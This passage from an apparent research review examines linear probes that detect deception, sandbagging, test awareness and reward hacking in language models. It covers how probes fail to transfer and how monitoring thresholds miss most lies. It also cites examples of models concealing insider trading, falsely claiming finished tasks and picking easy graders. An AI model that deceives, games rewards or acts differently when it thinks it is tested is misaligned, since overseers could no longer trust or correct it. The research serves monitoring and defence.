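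Before the reasoning, the activations predict the decision hardly better than the text does, and the difference is well within the uncertainty. The last row works as a positive control, showing that this kind of probe detects the decision when a policy settles it at the prompt.

When Mendi and Bent probed the whole data set together, they found an earlier signal. Examples where the assistant should speak came from reconstructed scenarios, while many of the silent examples came from ordinary background dialogue, so a probe could predict the decision by detecting the conversation's source. When they compared only examples from the same family of scenarios, the early signal fell close to the text baseline.

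They also probed at several points during the reasoning. AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 until three quarters of the way through, then jumped to 0.976 at the end. They conclude that the decision forms late. But a chain of reasoning often ends with its conclusion, so the last probe may be detecting a decision the model has just written down. A text classifier that was also given the written reasoning would be a better baseline for that probe.

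A probe can also score low before the reasoning because the model samples its words at random, which limits how well any probe on the prompt can predict the model's decision. There was a similar limit for the mouse's choices.

Changing the reasoning gives more direct evidence. When Mendi and Bent cut the model's reasoning off halfway, many decisions changed, but even more changed when they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length. Keeping the first half therefore kept more decisions the same as with full reasoning, so the content of the reasoning has a modest effect on the decision, in addition to the larger effect of reasoning at all.

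These results are evidence against the claim that this model had already decided, but only in this setting. On complete conversations, however, Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal beyond what the text provided, and they cite work on question answering in which models encoded the final answer before reasoning. Even a reliable early signal might show only that the model leaned toward an answer. To show that it had decided, researchers would have to find that its reasoning rarely overturns the early prediction, even when the conversation does not make the answer obvious.

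### Deception probes outside their training data

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, describe an influential 2025 study in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect deception. The training examples were pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive, and role-playing scenarios. The researchers tested the probes in more realistic settings, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging). The probes did well in several settings, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not consider them robust enough to be the only defence. Al Zami and colleagues describe one weakness of such probes, which can respond to a scenario about deception rather than to a deceptive reply.

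Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used four of these data sets to investigate why transfer fails. They trained a probe on role-playing replies by Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on the other three sets. It scored an AUROC of 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, but did worse on the other two:

| Test data | Ordinary probe | 19 selected components | Best selection found with test labels |
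|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Probes trained directly on the three test sets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations contained the information needed to detect deception. The ordinary probe had learned the wrong direction, probably because the role-playing replies differ in ways that help to separate them but are unrelated to deception elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe may use such features even when the network encodes the concept perfectly.

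The remedy was to restrict what the probe could learn. Yoo and Skapars first computed the 100 principal components of the role-playing activations, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. For each component, a language model described the examples with the highest and lowest values and rated how well the contrast would generalise. The researchers kept the 19 components that received the top rating in two runs and refitted the probe on those alone. On the insider-trading reports, this closed

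(0.881 − 0.706) / (0.929 − 0.706) ≈ 0.78

of the gap to the best selection. On sandbagging it closed only a quarter. The components that mattered most to the original probe transferred no better than the full set, which fits the explanation that it had relied on features specific to role-playing.

Mahadik and Skapars prompted a model to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and averaged the activations for each character. They then restricted their probes to the first three principal components of these averages. With Llama 3.2-3B, these probes transferred better than ordinary ones between most pairs of data sets, though they sometimes did worse on new examples from the data set they were trained on.

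Al Zami and colleagues could not reproduce this advantage on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on each of several sets of lies and tested them on the others. Ordinary probes averaged an AUROC of 0.983 on their own set and 0.732 on the others, while probes on the three character components averaged 0.639 on the others. A simpler detector, which scores each reply along the difference between the average deceptive and the average honest character, reached 0.832. Adding ten characters who deny or admit knowing something raised this to 0.916. On Qwen2.5-72B, however, the extended detector averaged 0.453, below the 0.559 of ordinary probes.

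Other evidence on transfer is also mixed. *Rift* (2026) reports that a detector built on Qwen recognises deception in two other model families and across languages. The prompts for lies were longer than the honest ones, but the result across languages held when the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), by contrast, probes trained for one type of deception ranked among the top three detectors of that type in only 8 of 16 cases. Several types were easy for many of the probes to detect, so the signals for different types probably overlap only partly.

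### Telling a lie from an honest denial

The hardest case in Al Zami and colleagues' study involves questions about hazardous subjects, where a model under pressure denies knowing answers it has shown it can give. Of Llama's 139 lies in this set, 125 were denials of knowledge, while most of its honest replies were not. Flagging every denial as a lie therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model's activations.

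To remove this shortcut, the researchers compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The three main character-based directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721. About 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733, so these results are no evidence that the character-based directions detect lying here. Random directions can score this high because the lies and the honest replies follow different questions, and the activations reflect the questions.

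Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction for knowledge instead of deception. They put the same scripted denial after general questions that the model could answer and after questions that nobody could answer. The direction was the difference between the average activations after the two kinds of question. It scored 0.793 on Llama's identical replies. On Mistral it scored 0.840, again clearly above the range of random directions. It was only just above that range on Qwen and fell inside it on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. Differences in topic may still explain part of the success, but this direction is closer to what makes a denial a lie, which is that the model knows the answer.

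### Probes for awareness of being tested

An agent might also change strategy when it recognises that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this recognition in six models. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model seemed to be talking to a real user or to an evaluator, and used the average difference in activations as a probe. At each model's best layer, the probe separated real user requests from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7.

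The models rarely mentioned being tested, and whether they did was only weakly correlated with the probe's output. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 and was usually about the same as for random directions. It was low partly because replies that mention testing are rare. If a share p of replies shows any sign of awareness, even a probe that ranks all of those replies above the rest has a correlation of only about √(3p(1 − p)). Counting each reply once, that is 0.41 for the model with the most such replies (6.1%) and 0.07 for the one with the fewest (0.17%). The low correlations are therefore weak evidence about whether the models act on what the probe measures.

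Heidari and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the activations of four models. In three of them, this raised the rating of how openly the model showed awareness of being tested by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while the effect in the fourth was irregular. At full strength, the added vector was as long as a typical activation vector, and some settings produced empty replies. The experiment shows that adding the direction can make models talk about tests, but not that recognising a test makes them behave better.

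It is also unclear how much such a probe measures about the model itself. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) presented the same tasks with six wordings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, giving 36 probes per model, one for each pair of wordings. Across four Qwen models of different sizes, the correlation between probe score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 with one pair and −0.82 with another. Differences between the models alone accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

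Noël scored these probes on a dataset in which the examples of tests are artificial multiple-choice questions and the rest are real user requests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) had used the same dataset to choose its best probes, though it also compared them with classifiers based on prompt length and special tokens. According to Noël, even directions with no information about testing reproduce a substantial part of the published scores. A score from one pair of wordings cannot support a claim that larger models recognise tests better, though this does not show that models fail to recognise them.

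### From a tendency to hack to an act of hacking

Researchers studying reward hacking can compare a probe's output with what the agent does next. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) placed agents in a text-based household game and added cheating actions, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. They had fine-tuned the agents on ordinary data, on examples of reward hacking, or on mixtures of the two.

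The score comes from a small classifier on features extracted from the activations. It predicted whether the next action would be an explicit cheat with an AUROC of 0.769, but its AUROC for bad actions in general was only 0.565. Adding facts about the situation and the model's uncertainty about its next words raised the AUROC for bad actions to 0.667. The agent trained only on hacking had the highest average score, yet an agent trained on a mixture cheated far more often.

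This is partly because Wilhelm and Kao trained the classifier on labels that recorded which fine-tuning a network had received, not whether the network was hacking at that moment. Such a classifier can identify an agent that tends to hack but still be poor at identifying the step at which it will do so. When an agent hacks also depends on the opportunities to cheat that the game offers.

Meek and colleagues chose a contrast closer to the decision. Their probe compares segments in which the model hacks with segments in which it explicitly declines to. Both tend to occur when the model is about to finish a task, so comparing hacking only with ordinary reasoning would partly detect that the end was near. To change the model's behaviour, they capped its activations along the probe's direction v, which has length 1:

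h′ = h − max(0, h·v − τ) · v

This resembles the minimal edit in the Sokoban study because it lowers only the values above the threshold τ. Meek and colleagues report that their edits significantly reduced hacking with little loss of the model's abilities, and that edits using directions found in coding tasks also reduced hacking outside those tasks. Wilhelm and Kao found that subtracting a hacking direction also reduced cheating, but only in some of the agents trained on mixtures.

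### Is a good prediction enough for monitoring?

A probe used only to flag lies has to be reliable in the settings where people will use it, which a high AUROC does not guarantee, but it does not have to explain how the model produces a lie.

In Al Zami and colleagues' study, an ordinary probe on Llama ranked lies about hazardous knowledge above honest answers with an AUROC of 0.936. When they set its threshold to flag 1% of replies to everyday instructions, it caught none of the 139 lies. This can happen when a new setting shifts all the scores. For example, if honest answers score around 0, lies score around 3 and the threshold is 5, the probe ranks the lies above the honest answers but flags none of them.

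Setting the threshold separately for each kind of data helps only partly. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 1% of each data set's own honest answers, their best detector caught 47% of the lies on average, and the ordinary probe caught 32%. If 100 of 100,000 replies were lies, a detector with a 47% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 47 lies and 999 honest replies. That may be acceptable for a first filter that uses little compute and passes suspicious replies to a classifier that uses more. Mahadik and Skapars say most developers use this arrangement. However, the 53 missed lies would never reach the second classifier.

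A detector based on the gap between honest and deceptive characters can beat an ordinary probe in one setting and lose to it in another, which makes it hard to choose between them in advance. Al Zami and colleagues tested their extended version of this detector on Llama with five sets of lies, none of them used for training. Its average AUROC was 0.899, compared with 0.778 for the ordinary probe. On eight data sets from an outside competition, which used other models, the ordinary probe did better, scoring 0.784 to the character-based detector's 0.705.

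Testing whether the model uses each direction would not have predicted this reversal. When the researchers added the character-based direction to Llama's activations, the rate at which it revealed a fact it had reason to hide fell from 0.48 to 0.20. Adding the ordinary probe's direction had no clear effect. The test covered only 27 scenarios, and the edited replies took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the edit may have worked through their style of speech. Still, the direction with more influence on behaviour was the worse detector on the new data. Interventions can help explain why a probe works, but developers still have to test it on models and kinds of deception that were not used to build it.
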